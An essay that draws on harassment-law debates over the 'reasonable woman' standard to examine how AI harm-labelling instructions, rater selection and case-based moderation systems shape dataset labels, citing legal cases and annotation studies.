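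The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *EEOC v. Prospect Airport Services* (2010). The judges called the idea that men welcome women's advances a stereotype and held that other men's preferences had no bearing on whether Lamas welcomed Munoz's advances. They reasoned that he might have thought adultery wrong, feared her husband, still been grieving or not found her attractive. Lamas had repeatedly told Munoz that he was not interested, which was enough for a jury to find her conduct unwelcome.

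The judges still assessed the seriousness of the conduct objectively, from the perspective of a reasonable victim in the same circumstances. They did not think Munoz's advances were severe "as these cases go", and said the claim would have failed if she had stopped after his first two refusals. But they concluded that a jury could find that more than six months of pressure and ridicule, which the managers knew about and did not stop, had made the workplace abusive.

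The trial court had adopted a reasonable man's viewpoint, as *Ellison* prescribes when a man complains. But it mistakenly used that viewpoint to predict what most men would enjoy, and then counted that prediction against a man who did not enjoy it. A label that records the majority answer of a target group carries a similar risk, because it may describe the group accurately and still be wrong about the member who complains.

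### Which woman is the reasonable woman?

Feminist critics raise a version of the same problem. Kerns, in *A Feminist Perspective* (2001), defends the reasonable woman standard but sets out their case against it. They argue that no two women have identical interests, and that the woman judges imagine may well be white, middle-class and heterosexual. The standard may also suggest that women are too fragile for the ordinary test. It can also give men an excuse, because a harasser can say he did nothing wrong and just failed to realise that a woman might mind.

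One response is to describe the imaginary woman in more detail. In *Nichols v. Frank* (1994), the Ninth Circuit listed race, age, physical or mental disability, and sexual orientation as traits it might add to the standard. Each added trait makes the viewpoint more specific but multiplies the number of viewpoints. Two sexes, five racial groups, three age bands and two orientations would already produce 60 reasonable people, and a court would need to know something about how each of them sees harassment.

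Jarratt (2004), in *Customizing the Reasonable-Woman Standard to Fit Emotionally and Financially Disabled Plaintiffs*, wanted courts to stop customizing the standard well before that point. She was responding to a 2003 case in which a woman said she had sex with her supervisor to keep her job at the California Institute of Technology. The Ninth Circuit asked whether a reasonable woman in her position would have believed her job depended on it. In a footnote, the judges left open whether a future court should imagine a reasonable woman with serious financial and emotional difficulties.

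Jarratt objected that an employer's liability would then depend on how those difficulties had affected the complainant's perception. Women who did not qualify for a tailored standard would also get less protection from the same law. Her objection is convincing where the employer could not have known about the difficulty, but weaker where a supervisor knowingly exploits an employee's desperation for money, because her difficulty is then part of what he did.

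Naming a trait in a jury instruction can also hurt the person it describes. In a Massachusetts case, *Muzzy v. Cahillane Motors* (2001), a lesbian employee accused another lesbian of harassment, and the judge told the jury to consider a "reasonable woman of lesbian orientation". The state's highest court upheld the instruction, partly because the employee's lawyer had agreed to it. The court advised judges to leave out irrelevant traits, keep the test objective, and take seriously a complainant's objection to an instruction that mentions her race, sex or orientation.

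*The "Reasonable Lesbian" Standard* (Heinzelmann, 2003) explains that a complainant might object to a standard that mentions her orientation because jurors who believe that lesbians are obsessed with sex may expect her to put up with more sexual remarks than other women. Heinzelmann would mention orientation only if it significantly affected how the complainant saw the conduct and the benefit outweighed the risk of prejudice. Anti-gay slurs are the clearest case, since jurors already know the complainant's orientation and may need to understand why she took the slurs as a threat.

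The evidence that lesbians form a separate group for this purpose is mixed. In a survey of 215 women that Heinzelmann cites, 51% of lesbians and 33% of heterosexual women had experienced non-sexual physical violence, but their rates of sexual violence did not differ significantly. By the *Ellison* majority's reasoning, these findings could justify a separate lesbian viewpoint on a threat of assault but hardly on a sexual advance.

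Adding more traits to the reasonable woman standard would still not have helped some of the women in the workplace that Hoffmann studied (Hoffmann 2004, in *Women treated differently*). The men there sorted their female colleagues into two groups and treated each differently, so the women had very different experiences of harassment. An employer in such a workplace could call the better-treated women as witnesses, present them as the reasonable ones and argue that the others were oversensitive. Hoffmann therefore favours a form of the reasonable victim standard, which would focus on what happened to the person complaining.

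Kerns answers these objections by making the standard flexible. Her reasonable woman shares the complainant's feelings and personality, and the standard also accounts for conditions that affect women generally, such as lower pay and a greater risk of rape. Kerns denies that this makes women look weak, since the law would be recognising their circumstances. But in *Ellison*, the standard was meant to identify reactions that an employer need not accommodate. It does this less well the more the reasonable woman resembles the complainant, and if she has all of the complainant's feelings, she will always agree with the complainant.

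### Reasonableness as consensus

Blackwood thought the word "reasonable" was a bigger problem than the word "person". She drew on the legal scholar Nancy Ehrenreich, who argued in 1990 that courts treat reasonableness as whatever most people in a society accept. A judge who applies such a standard appears neutral but enforces the habits of those with the power to set them. In *Rabidue*, for example, the majority discounted the posters because people saw similar pictures at newsstands, in cinemas and on television.

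Harassment law exists to change some of those habits, so a test based on them works against the law's purpose. Replacing the reasonable man with a reasonable woman may not help. Judges traditionally pictured the reasonable man as someone who mows the lawn in his shirtsleeves, and Blackwood suspected that the reasonable woman would turn out to be his wife, who has learned to live with his behaviour. The judge in *Robinson v. Jacksonville Shipyards*, a 1991 case about a Florida shipyard, saw a similar danger in measuring a workplace against its own past. If women must accept the existing level of abuse, only those who can stand it will apply for jobs there and stay, and their tolerance will then look like evidence that the workplace is acceptable.

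Blackwood proposed dropping the objective part of the test. A court would still decide whether the conduct was harassment based on sex, whether it was unwelcome and whether it harmed the complainant, but not whether another woman would have reacted as she did. Blackwood compared this to the rule in injury law that someone who carelessly hits a person with an unusually thin skull is liable for the full injury, even if anyone else would have had only a bump.

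Blackwood addressed the objection that this would give one oversensitive employee too much power over an employer. Blackwood replied that the employee must first indicate that the behaviour is unwelcome, and that the employer becomes liable only if it then fails to act. This would work well for someone like Lamas, who said no many times and told his managers. It would work less well for minor remarks, because a court would have no way to dismiss a sincere complaint as too minor for the law. The thin-skull rule would not solve this problem, because it determines how much a wrongdoer must pay, not whether there was a wrong. A year later, the Supreme Court ruled out Blackwood's approach in *Harris* by requiring both an objective and a subjective test.

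Her criticism of consensus also applies to a panel made up entirely of women. If most of them have learned to put up with a certain kind of remark, the majority will call it acceptable. Whoever chooses the panel still has to decide whether the group's customs should set the threshold.

### How far women and men differ

Judge Keith justified the reasonable woman standard in *Rabidue* by citing a "wide divergence" between most women's views of appropriate sexual conduct and men's. Blumenthal's 1998 meta-analysis, *The Reasonable Woman Standard*, tested that claim by pooling the results of many studies. Earlier reviewers had summarised the research without pooling the results and found only minimal support for the claim.

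Rotundo, Nguyen and Sackett (2001), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Gender Differences in Perceptions of Sexual Harassment*, combined 62 studies. Women were more likely than men to regard behaviour as harassment, with an overall difference of d = 0.30, according to Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Examination of Gender Differences in Sexual Harassment Perception*. The statistic d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group:

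d = (women's average − men's average) / standard deviation

If answers in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.30 means the average woman judges more strictly than about 62% of men. A randomly chosen woman would judge more strictly than a randomly chosen man about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the sexes did not differ.

*Gender and the definition of sexual harassment*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies, found a correlation of 0.16 between sex and how broadly people define harassment. Squaring the correlation shows that sex accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation is equivalent to a d of about 0.33, so the two analyses agree closely, although they probably share many studies. Both found a small but consistent difference between women and men, and most of the disagreement is within each sex.

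These averages could hide other differences between the groups, such as age or type of job. Blair (2013), in *Severe or Pervasive*, tried to remove such influences using a 1994 government survey of US federal employees. Of the almost 13,200 people who were sent questionnaires, 4,259 women and 3,560 men replied. They said whether each of six kinds of uninvited behaviour, from sexual teasing to pressure for sexual favours, would be harassment if it came from a supervisor or from a co-worker. After Blair controlled for personal and workplace characteristics, women were up to 13.8 percentage points more likely than men to answer "definitely" or "probably" yes.

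Blair took this as support for the reasonable woman standard. The gap shows that men's answers are a poor substitute for women's on some questions. But the employees were deciding whether a type of behaviour was harassment at all. A court has to decide whether particular conduct was severe or pervasive enough to make a workplace abusive, and women and men could agree about that even if they disagree about which types of behaviour are harassment.

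A modest gap between women and men can reverse the majority answer when opinion is evenly divided. In the 1987 round of the same survey, 64% of women and 47% of men considered unwelcome sexual remarks to be harassment, so a majority vote among women would label such remarks harassment and a majority vote among men would not. A person's sex is still a weak guide to that person's answer, since 36% of the women did not call the remarks harassment and nearly half of the men did.

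A gap of the same size between the sexes would not change the majority view of conduct that nearly everyone condemns or nearly everyone accepts. In a 1996 experiment whose results are consistent with this, Mary Gowan and Raymond Zimmermann gave 215 people seventeen harassment cases and asked whether the complainant should win. The results were mixed, but women generally found ambiguous conduct more offensive than men did. Blair also reports that in Rotundo and colleagues' analysis, the gap between the sexes was greatest for hostile-environment conduct, where courts have the most trouble deciding what counts as harassment.

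### Whether naming a viewpoint changes decisions

Even if women and men differ, telling jurors to think like a reasonable woman may not make them do so. Blackwood predicted that it would not. She thought judges and jurors would find conduct reasonable if they would engage in it themselves, whichever viewpoint the law told them to take.

Elizabeth Shoenfelt and colleagues tested the instruction in 2002. Blair reports that men in their experiment were less likely than women to see certain advances as harassment, but the standard participants had to apply made no difference. This result supports Blackwood's prediction. The instruction could still work sometimes, because an experiment can miss a small effect and people evaluating a case alone may respond differently from a jury arguing over a verdict. But the result shows that a difference between groups is not, by itself, evidence that people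 will answer differently when an instruction names one of those groups.

The size of the gap also limits what such an instruction could achieve. If it made every man answer as women do, a male judge's chance of calling the sexual remarks in the 1987 question harassment would rise from 47% to 64%. On a jury with equal numbers of men and women, the expected share calling them harassment would rise only from about 56% to 64%, because the women's answers would stay the same. The 13.8-point gap in Blair's 1994 data would allow a shift of about seven points on such a jury. A jury's voting rule could enlarge or shrink the effect of these shifts in individual opinion on the verdict. To move opinion further, the instruction would have to change women's answers too, for example by making everyone apply a lower threshold.

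Real cases show that the standard's wording can do little on its own to change a verdict. In *Yates v. Avco Corp.* (1987), a Sixth Circuit panel adopted Keith's viewpoint. The case concerned a secretary whose boss had harassed her for months. She came back unexpectedly from sick leave, found him working at the next desk and resigned. The panel said it was applying the reasonable woman standard but held that resigning was unreasonable. Blackwood complained that the panel never examined whether a woman in that position would have found the situation unbearable. Teresa Harris also lost in a trial court that applied a woman's viewpoint, while Stephens rejected that viewpoint and still wanted Ellison to have a trial.

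Jurors who hear only the phrase "reasonable woman" have to interpret it using their own experience. Kerns accepts that a man may do so by thinking of his wife, mother or sister, but she also wants him to consider the complainant's testimony about what she feared and why. Heinzelmann would have a lesbian complainant present examples of anti-gay remarks that led to violence, or figures on how many gay people fear assault. The judge in the shipyard case relied on expert testimony about how the pictures and remarks affected women over time. Shoenfelt and colleagues' result concerns the choice of standard and does not show how much jurors would change their minds after hearing such evidence.

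## Deciding what question raters should answer

Jurors told to think like a reasonable woman may judge as they would have anyway, and a phrase in a labelling instruction may have just as little effect on raters. A dataset builder still has to write the instruction, and raters will decide for themselves whatever it leaves out. The builder can ask raters for their own reaction, a typical person's, or that of a reasonable member of the target group. The builder can also tell them to apply a written policy or follow earlier decisions on similar texts.

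### One comment, five questions

One rater could honestly give every answer in this table about the earlier comment "They should go back where they came from", posted under a news story about immigration.

| Standard | Instruction | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Own reaction | Do you personally find this comment offensive? | No. I've heard it a hundred times. |
| Typical person | Would a typical reader of this site find it offensive? | No. Most of them would call it rough politics. |
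| Reasonable member of the target group | Would a reasonable immigrant reading the thread find it offensive? | Yes. It tells people who live here that they don't belong. |
| Written policy | Does it call for excluding people because of nationality or immigration status? | Yes. It wants them to leave, and the story shows who "they" are. |
| Precedents | Moderators kept "Deport anyone who overstays a visa" and removed "Go home, nobody wants you". Which decision fits this comment? | The removal, though it's close. |

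The rater's opinion of the comment is the same in every row. A dataset that recorded only "offensive" or "normal" would not show which question the rater had answered.

Raters who say whether a typical reader would find a text harmful are making a prediction. A developer could check it by polling readers, but a developer who can afford the poll doesn't need the prediction. Raters' answers about what a reasonable immigrant would find harmful are harder to check, because a poll of immigrants would include unreasonable people without identifying them.

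Researchers sometimes treat such wordings as interchangeable. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Maarten Sap and colleagues asked raters how offensive each post seemed "to you" and how offensive it could seem "to anyone". The two answers correlated at 0.86 overall, and the researchers averaged them into one score. On vulgar posts the correlation was only 0.70, so one answer accounted for about half of the variation in the other (0.70² = 0.49). Even a high correlation would not make the questions equivalent, because answers to one could still be consistently higher. If every rater answered one point higher for "anyone", the correlation would be 1, but a filter with a fixed cut-off would remove more posts if it used the "anyone" ratings.

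Even a question that names the target group can leave open whose viewpoint raters should take. Arhin and colleagues tried several instructions, including one that asked whether a text would be toxic if its *author* belonged to the group it targets. A settled immigrant might well write the comment about newer arrivals, and another immigrant might read it as a threat. A rater could therefore answer no to that question and yes to the one in the table.

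Raters' answers also depend on what they think the consequences will be. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged outfits against a dress code. They were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code banned, apparently because a violation suggests a penalty. The policy question in the table asks about features. If a developer instead asked "Does this comment violate our policy?", fewer raters would probably flag the comment, although both questions apply the same rule.

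### Descriptive and prescriptive instructions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instructions for raters. Descriptive instructions encourage raters to use their own opinions, so the dataset works like a detailed survey of what people believe. Prescriptive instructions tell raters to set their opinions aside and apply one belief set out in the dataset creators' guidelines. They argue that neither kind is better in general, but that dataset creators should choose one deliberately.

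One experiment compared descriptive and prescriptive questions. Sixty raters in the UK, in three groups of 20, each labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had to disregard what others might think. The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition, which counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and targeted either a protected group or people because they belonged to one.

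| Instruction | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Each post's three original raters had split two to one, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. For someone writing instructions, the most useful result is from the control group, whose raters were given a definition and asked for objective judgments. They agreed with each other no more than raters giving their own opinions did, and they disagreed about much the same posts. The definition did not explain what "abusive" meant, so they seem to have decided for themselves. Raters can therefore give personal opinions even when an instruction sounds prescriptive, and the dataset's users may mistake those opinions for a policy.

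High agreement in the guideline group shows that people can apply a belief they may not hold, but agreement could have been just as high under guidelines written without regard for the people the posts attacked.

The choice matters because each kind of dataset is good for different work. With descriptive labels, a researcher can study how groups differ, model their views separately, or estimate how many users would accept a model's decision. But as with a survey, the researcher has to define the population and recruit enough people from it. In one study, Sap and colleagues collected labels from 641 people but covered only 15 posts. Reducing such labels to a majority vote wastes most of that effort.

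Prescriptive labels suit a company that has to enforce one policy consistently. When raters disagree, either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap. Facebook's guidelines ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021, but even guidelines that long don't cover every post, so raters fill the gaps with their own judgment.

Röttger and colleagues placed 11 datasets of hateful or abusive English text on a scale from descriptive to prescriptive. They put only five firmly at either end. The remaining six combined brief definitions with room for opinion, and two of those did not clearly lean either way.

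Asking raters for their own reaction sets a descriptive standard, while asking them to apply policies or precedents sets a prescriptive one. The reasonable-immigrant question fits neither class well. Raters must put their own reactions aside, as under a prescriptive standard, but they get no guidelines for working out the answer. A developer who uses the question without further explanation should expect results similar to the control group's.

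### What perspectivism leaves undecided

Perspectivists favour keeping raters' differing answers. Fleisig and colleagues sympathise with that aim but argue that perspectivist researchers often avoid saying what a system ought to do. That depends on whether the question has a correct answer and, if it doesn't, on whose views count and whether they count equally. When researchers define hate speech only by adding up raters' answers, people who disagree with the definition can't point to the part they object to, as they could with a written rule.

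Dataset builders must also decide how much disagreement to allow. For a painting of a bird, "painting" and "bird" are both reasonable labels, but "cat" is an error. Most people would accept both "offensive" and "normal" as sincere answers about the immigration comment. If a rater calls a death threat against immigrants "normal", the builder has to either keep that answer as a viewpoint or delete it as a mistake. Either choice puts a prescriptive limit on a dataset that looks purely descriptive. Fleisig and colleagues want builders to publish such limits and their reasons for discarding data.

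Trying to preserve raters' different perspectives creates other problems. Judging raters by how often they disagree with the others would exclude honest minorities, so builders can instead ask each rater the same question twice to check for consistency. Group membership explains only some of the disagreement. In an earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues, raters' race helped predict their hate speech labels, but gender and education did not. Their social media use and their views on whether online toxicity is a problem helped greatly. Asking small or marginalised groups for more labels also takes their time and some of their privacy, perhaps without giving them a better service. Most perspectivist researchers still test their models against majority labels, partly because a model usually gives one answer and the field has few other ways to score it.

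Fleisig and colleagues argue that even if each user had a filter that reflected their own views, somebody would still have to decide when personalisation is appropriate. A personalised model could, for example, reinforce a user's belief in misinformation. Personalisation also works poorly for comments that other people can see. Hiding the immigration comment from an immigrant leaves it visible to everyone else in the thread, who may answer it or join in.

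Using a single majority label also means taking a position without stating it, so none of this is a reason to go back to one. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of practices from "democratic" to "expert-driven". A community setting its own norms should hear from all its members, while a medical task needs people with medical training. On some questions, experience as a member of the target group is a form of expertise. They also recommend telling raters what the labels are for. In a survey of Mechanical Turk workers that they cite, over two-thirds thought knowing the purpose of a confusing task would help them do it.

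### Reasonable is not average

A "reasonable person" standard falls between counting opinions and writing a complete rule. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes that researchers make this standard an explicit goal for AI systems, so that a model doing a person's job behaves at least as well as a reasonable person would in the same circumstances.

Rane stresses that a reasonable person is not an average one. The average driver may sometimes text at the wheel, but a court will still call it unreasonable. In an 1837 English case, a man whose badly built haystack burned down his neighbour's property argued that he was not clever enough to have foreseen the fire. The court held him to the same standard as everyone else. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse a model's harmful output by saying models are known to be erratic.

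Most of Rane's examples concern how someone should act, but a harm label usually concerns how someone would receive a text, and the two judgments can differ. Suppose a model translates a historical pamphlet and keeps its slurs. A reasonable translator would do that, but a reasonable member of the insulted group might still find the result painful to read. A rater asked only about "a reasonable person" would not know which of these people to imagine.

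Contract law is closer to labelling, because courts there ask how a listener would understand the words. In a 1907 case, an employee threatened to quit unless his contract was renewed. The company president told him to carry on and not worry, but later denied having promised anything. The court enforced the promise because a reasonable person could have understood his words as one, whatever he had meant. The *Ellison* majority read Gray's letters in much the same way, from the recipient's perspective.

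Numbers can inform such a judgment without deciding it. In a 1998 case, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a man who keeps a gun in his car "carries" it. The majority searched newspaper databases, found that about a third of the uses of "carry" did not mean carrying something on the person, and adopted the broader meaning. Justice Ginsburg accepted the count but replied that the other two-thirds supported the narrower meaning.

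Rane offers no experiment and no procedure for measuring reasonableness, and doubts that anyone could quantify it in advance. Raters are therefore left with what lawyers call a standard, like "don't drive too fast in bad weather", rather than a rule, like "don't exceed 25 miles per hour". Standards cover more situations but are harder to apply consistently. Rane also wants ordinary people to be able to challenge what a system treats as reasonable, because ideas of reasonableness change over time and vary between places. People once thought it unreasonable for women to practise law, and a model built in the United States to spot poachers in an African park may flag a farmer shooting a predator that attacks his livestock.

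### Following earlier decisions

Courts keep vague standards fairly consistent by making new rulings fit old ones. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tried this with harm labels. For each new comment, their software finds the 15 past cases closest in meaning. A person or a language model marks each case as a precedent or as not applicable, without having to explain why. The decisions in the cases marked as precedents then determine the decision on the new comment.

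They compared giving people or models precedents with giving them written rules. In three communities on the discussion site Reddit, the task was to predict whether moderators had kept or removed a comment. In two other tests, the task was to match toxicity ratings, from 1 to 5, from two groups of people who had seen toxic comments online. One group had also been targets themselves, and the other had not. In all, 95 people took part. The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when precedents replaced rules.

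| Whose judgments to match | Gain for people | Gain for models |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Raters who had not | 16.7 | 23.6 |

The precedents helped mainly when they were binding. After marking the cases, participants gave a final answer that did not have to follow the precedents they had selected. In four of the five groups, these free answers were not statistically significantly more accurate than answers based on written rules. Participants seem to have recognised the relevant decisions but then let their own opinions influence their answers.

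AmItheAsshole, where users ask strangers to judge their conduct in a quarrel, was the exception. Free answers did 20 points better there than the written rules, and binding precedents gave no significant gain. Chen and Zhang suggest that there was less for precedents to clear up because the moderators tolerate so much ambiguity, but did not test this.

Accuracy in these experiments means agreement with decisions a group has already made. The precedents came from the same source as those decisions, so unsurprisingly the precedents predicted them better than general guidelines did. If Reddit moderators had routinely overlooked insults to immigrants, a rater following precedent would have scored well by overlooking them too. The results for people who had been targets are more encouraging, because they suggest that a small set of a group's past judgments can convey its view better than general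 guidelines can.

By late 2026 the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu had built a moderation system almost entirely from cases. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system handles posts that stir up hostility between men and women. A model first turns each post into a structured summary that keeps the riskiest phrases word for word. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar posts from a library of 40,000. Each retrieved post gets one vote for its own label if the new post is similar enough to it, and the required similarity varies from case to case. When no case qualifies, a person reviews the post.

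Twenty expert moderators labelled 50,000 posts as safe or as low, middle or high risk. A policy change then altered the correct label for 10,000 of them. The figures below are averages across the four risk levels. For each level, precision is the share of posts given that label that were labelled correctly, and recall is the share of posts needing that label that received it.

| System | Original policy (precision / recall) | Revised policy (precision / recall) |
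|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |
| Class-RAG, a trained classifier shown similar cases | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |

A model given the policy but no examples did far worse, with precision between 40% and 57% under the original policy, depending on the risk level. The model was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, and a stronger one might have applied the policy better.

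CaseLaw could adapt to the new policy because its votes come directly from the labels in its case library, and its developers replaced the labels of the affected cases. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 stored cases were affected, and someone had to know what the new policy required for each one. CaseLaw therefore used the precedents to apply the company's policy, as its moderators understood it, to new posts, and the precedents did not supply a separate viewpoint.

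Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on an accurate, balanced and up-to-date library. A cluster of near-identical cases can repeat one labelling error many times and outweigh the other cases. Developers can also combine cases with rules. *CHAIRO* (April 2026) trains a model to produce similar examples, work out a rule from them and apply it, so a reviewer can inspect the rule.

### Where the legal comparison holds

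Burns divides the courts' dispute over harassment into two themes, how much harm the law should require and from whose perspective to judge it. Instructions to raters need to separate these too. The question "Would a reasonable immigrant find this offensive?" specifies the viewpoint but lets each rater decide how much harm counts as offensive. Teresa Harris lost her trial even though the court took a reasonable woman's viewpoint. Similarly, raters can accurately imagine a target group's reaction to a comment and still not label it harmful if they think only threats of violence count. Deepak Kumar and colleagues separated the two questions in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021). They asked raters how toxic they personally found a comment, on a five-point scale, and then whether it should be removed or allowed, or whether that depended on context.

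Offence alone should not decide the matter either. In *Harris*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend Title VII to conduct that is "merely offensive", because the statute protects people's working conditions. A platform or chatbot developer has no such statute, so it has to say what its labels protect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) offers one answer in its instructions for model raters, which define toxic comments partly as those likely to make someone "leave a discussion". Like the legal test, this definition ties harm to a person's ability to take part. But it doesn't specify who "someone" is, and the immigration comment could drive most of the immigrants out of a thread while everyone else stays.

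Common practice is no defence in harassment law, at least where courts follow *Ellison*. This is a serious problem for two of the five standards, the typical reader and moderators' precedents. If a site's readers have grown used to anti-immigrant remarks, and those who minded have left, the typical reader will find the remarks acceptable, and the moderators' precedents may preserve the same habits. Raters can still use local norms to work out what a remark means, such as whether a swear word on a gaming forum is friendly, without using those norms to decide how much abuse people must put up with.

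The hardest part of the comparison is that calling a reaction reasonable requires reasons. Suppose a developer polls 100 immigrants and 35 call the comment threatening. The developer learns that this reaction is common, but not whether it is justified, or whether the other 65 disagree or have merely learned to ignore such remarks. The trial court in Rudolpho Lamas's case wrongly judged his situation by what most men would welcome. To judge whether the 35 reacted reasonably, a rater would need to know why they felt threatened, perhaps because the same words had come before an attack in their town. None of the case-based systems requires this. Chen and Zhang dropped written arguments to save labour, and although the CaseLaw library stores a rationale with each case, its votes use only the labels.

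The wording should also make clear whether one reasonable objection is enough. In *Ellison* the appeals court held that a reasonable woman *could* see Gray's conduct as Ellison did, which entitled her to a trial. At trial, the question is whether a reasonable person *would* find the workplace abusive. For the immigration comment, a rater who had heard from the 35 might well answer yes to "could" and no to "would". Developers should ask the "could" question if they want to find every text worth a second look, but not if they intend to delete comments automatically.

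### Where the comparison breaks down

Courts judge harassment by conduct over time, but a harm label usually covers one text. Sterling Gray's first invitation to lunch would pass any filter. So would many of the remarks that together make a workplace unbearable, which is why the legal test covers conduct that is severe *or* pervasive. A rater who sees a single comment can judge only severity. Showing more context helps a little. One version of the instructions in *"You" Is Not Toxic* includes the comment being replied to, which would show whether "they" refers to immigrants or visiting football fans, but not that the same author had written to the same person thirty times.

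A court also has a complainant, who can testify about whether she actually found her workplace abusive, which is half of the *Harris* test. Often nobody has complained about a text in a dataset, and no immigrant may ever have read the comment that the rater is judging. The rater has to imagine the injured person and that person's reasons. The author is also absent and can't explain that the remark was a quotation or a joke.

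Court procedure also differs from labeling. *Kerry Ellison v. Nicholas F. Brady, Secretary of the Treasury* recounts that before Ellison went to court, the EEOC had affirmed the Treasury Department's rejection of her complaint for a different reason, that the agency had done enough to stop Gray. She sued in September 1987 and did not win the right to a trial until 1991. At each stage, someone had to give a reason that the next decision-maker could examine. An ordinary label takes seconds and usually comes without a reason. Chen and Zhang tested a slower method, which took 30 to 45 minutes for ten comments and cost $15, or $1.50 per judgment. A developer could afford that for a few thousand difficult texts, but hardly for every item in a large training set.

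Errors also have different consequences. A wrong verdict mainly affects the people in the case, and if it is later cited as a precedent, lawyers can argue that the facts differ or that the earlier judges were mistaken. But a classifier may use a wrong label to judge millions of texts, and the people affected cannot find out which label was responsible. Human review catches only some of these errors. CaseLaw refers a post to a person only when nothing in its library is similar enough, or when two labels tie both on votes and on the average similarity of the cases behind them. If a post closely resembles several wrongly labelled cases, CaseLaw makes a confident decision without human review.

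## Choosing raters and measuring how groups differ

Once a developer has settled what question to ask, they have to choose raters. The mix of groups on the panel affects the labels only if those groups judge harm differently. If they do, the developer needs to know which texts are affected and by how much, but most harm datasets have too few raters per text to show this.

### Comparing two groups on one conversation

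*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Of 104 people in the United States who were asked whether the reply was safe, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 16 of 23 (70%) called it unsafe, compared with 9 of 25 white raters (36%). Homan and colleagues suggest that a history of racist violence makes Black raters more alert to the subject.

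The gap is 34 percentage points, but with so few people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 7 to 60 points. Homan and colleagues also picked this conversation as an illustration, and the most striking example among hundreds is usually striking partly by chance.

A dataset with three raters from each group would often miss even a gap this large. Suppose that 70% of all Black raters and 36% of all white raters would call the reply unsafe. If each three-person panel decided by majority, there would be only a 55% chance that the Black panel called the reply unsafe and the white panel did not. The panels would agree 38% of the time, and in the remaining 6% or so of cases only the white panel would call the reply unsafe.

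By the usual statistical conventions, a researcher needs about 30 raters per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 34 percentage points on a single text. Detecting a 13-point gap on a text that divides people evenly takes about 230 per group. Researchers therefore usually look for patterns across many texts, which works only if the groups rated the same texts. If Black raters were given more of the racist conversations, they would call more conversations unsafe even if they judged each one exactly as white raters did.

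### Separating groups from individuals

Pooling many texts creates another problem, because one person's answers resemble each other. A severe rater who judges 350 conversations will be severe 350 times, and a simple count would treat those answers as 350 independent pieces of evidence about the rater's group. A multilevel model avoids this by giving each rater and each conversation its own adjustment. In simplified form, the model that Homan and colleagues used is:

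rating = α + rater + conversation + β × group + error

Here α is the overall average. The rater term is how much stricter or more lenient a rater is than others in the same group, and the conversation term is how harmful people generally find the conversation. β is the average difference between the group and a comparison group, and the error term covers whatever is left. A researcher can also let β vary by conversation, which makes sense if two groups agree about medical misinformation but not about lynching.

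Homan and colleagues fitted models of this kind to 1,340 conversations and 252 raters. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own once the model accounted for the raters' other characteristics. Combinations mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. But the models that included these combinations predicted ratings only about as well as the models without them.

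The pool included ten Indigenous raters. Raters judged about 400 conversations each on average, so ten people could supply thousands of ratings, but the model's estimates for this group were still very uncertain. For Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education, it estimated that the odds of calling a conversation unsafe were 3.12 times those of comparable white raters, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 15.71. The true odds could be slightly lower than those of the white raters or nearly sixteen times as high. Homan and colleagues call the estimate "staggering", but one or two strict people could have produced most of it. Another thousand ratings from the same ten people would measure their own judgments more precisely but add almost no information about other Indigenous people.

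Their advice to developers with limited money is to give each rater fewer conversations and hire more raters for each conversation.

### Studies up to 2024

Early studies had to choose between many raters and many texts. *Annotators with Attitudes* opted for many raters, with 641 people rating 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59. The raters' beliefs were more informative than their race. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, or who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted, rated these posts as less racist, and people who thought hate speech harms its targets rated them as more racist.

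African American English is a set of dialects common among Black Americans, and both people and classifiers often mistake it for toxic language. The researchers expected white raters to find posts in African American English more offensive than Black raters did, but found no significant difference. In a second study, two Black raters, two white liberals and two white conservatives judged each of 571 posts. Conservative raters found the posts in African American English more offensive than other raters did. A panel with a suitable racial mix could therefore still over-flag Black speech if its members' politics were unbalanced. However, the scales used to measure raters' beliefs partly overlap with the rating task, because someone who says that hate speech is harmful has partly answered whether a hateful post is offensive.

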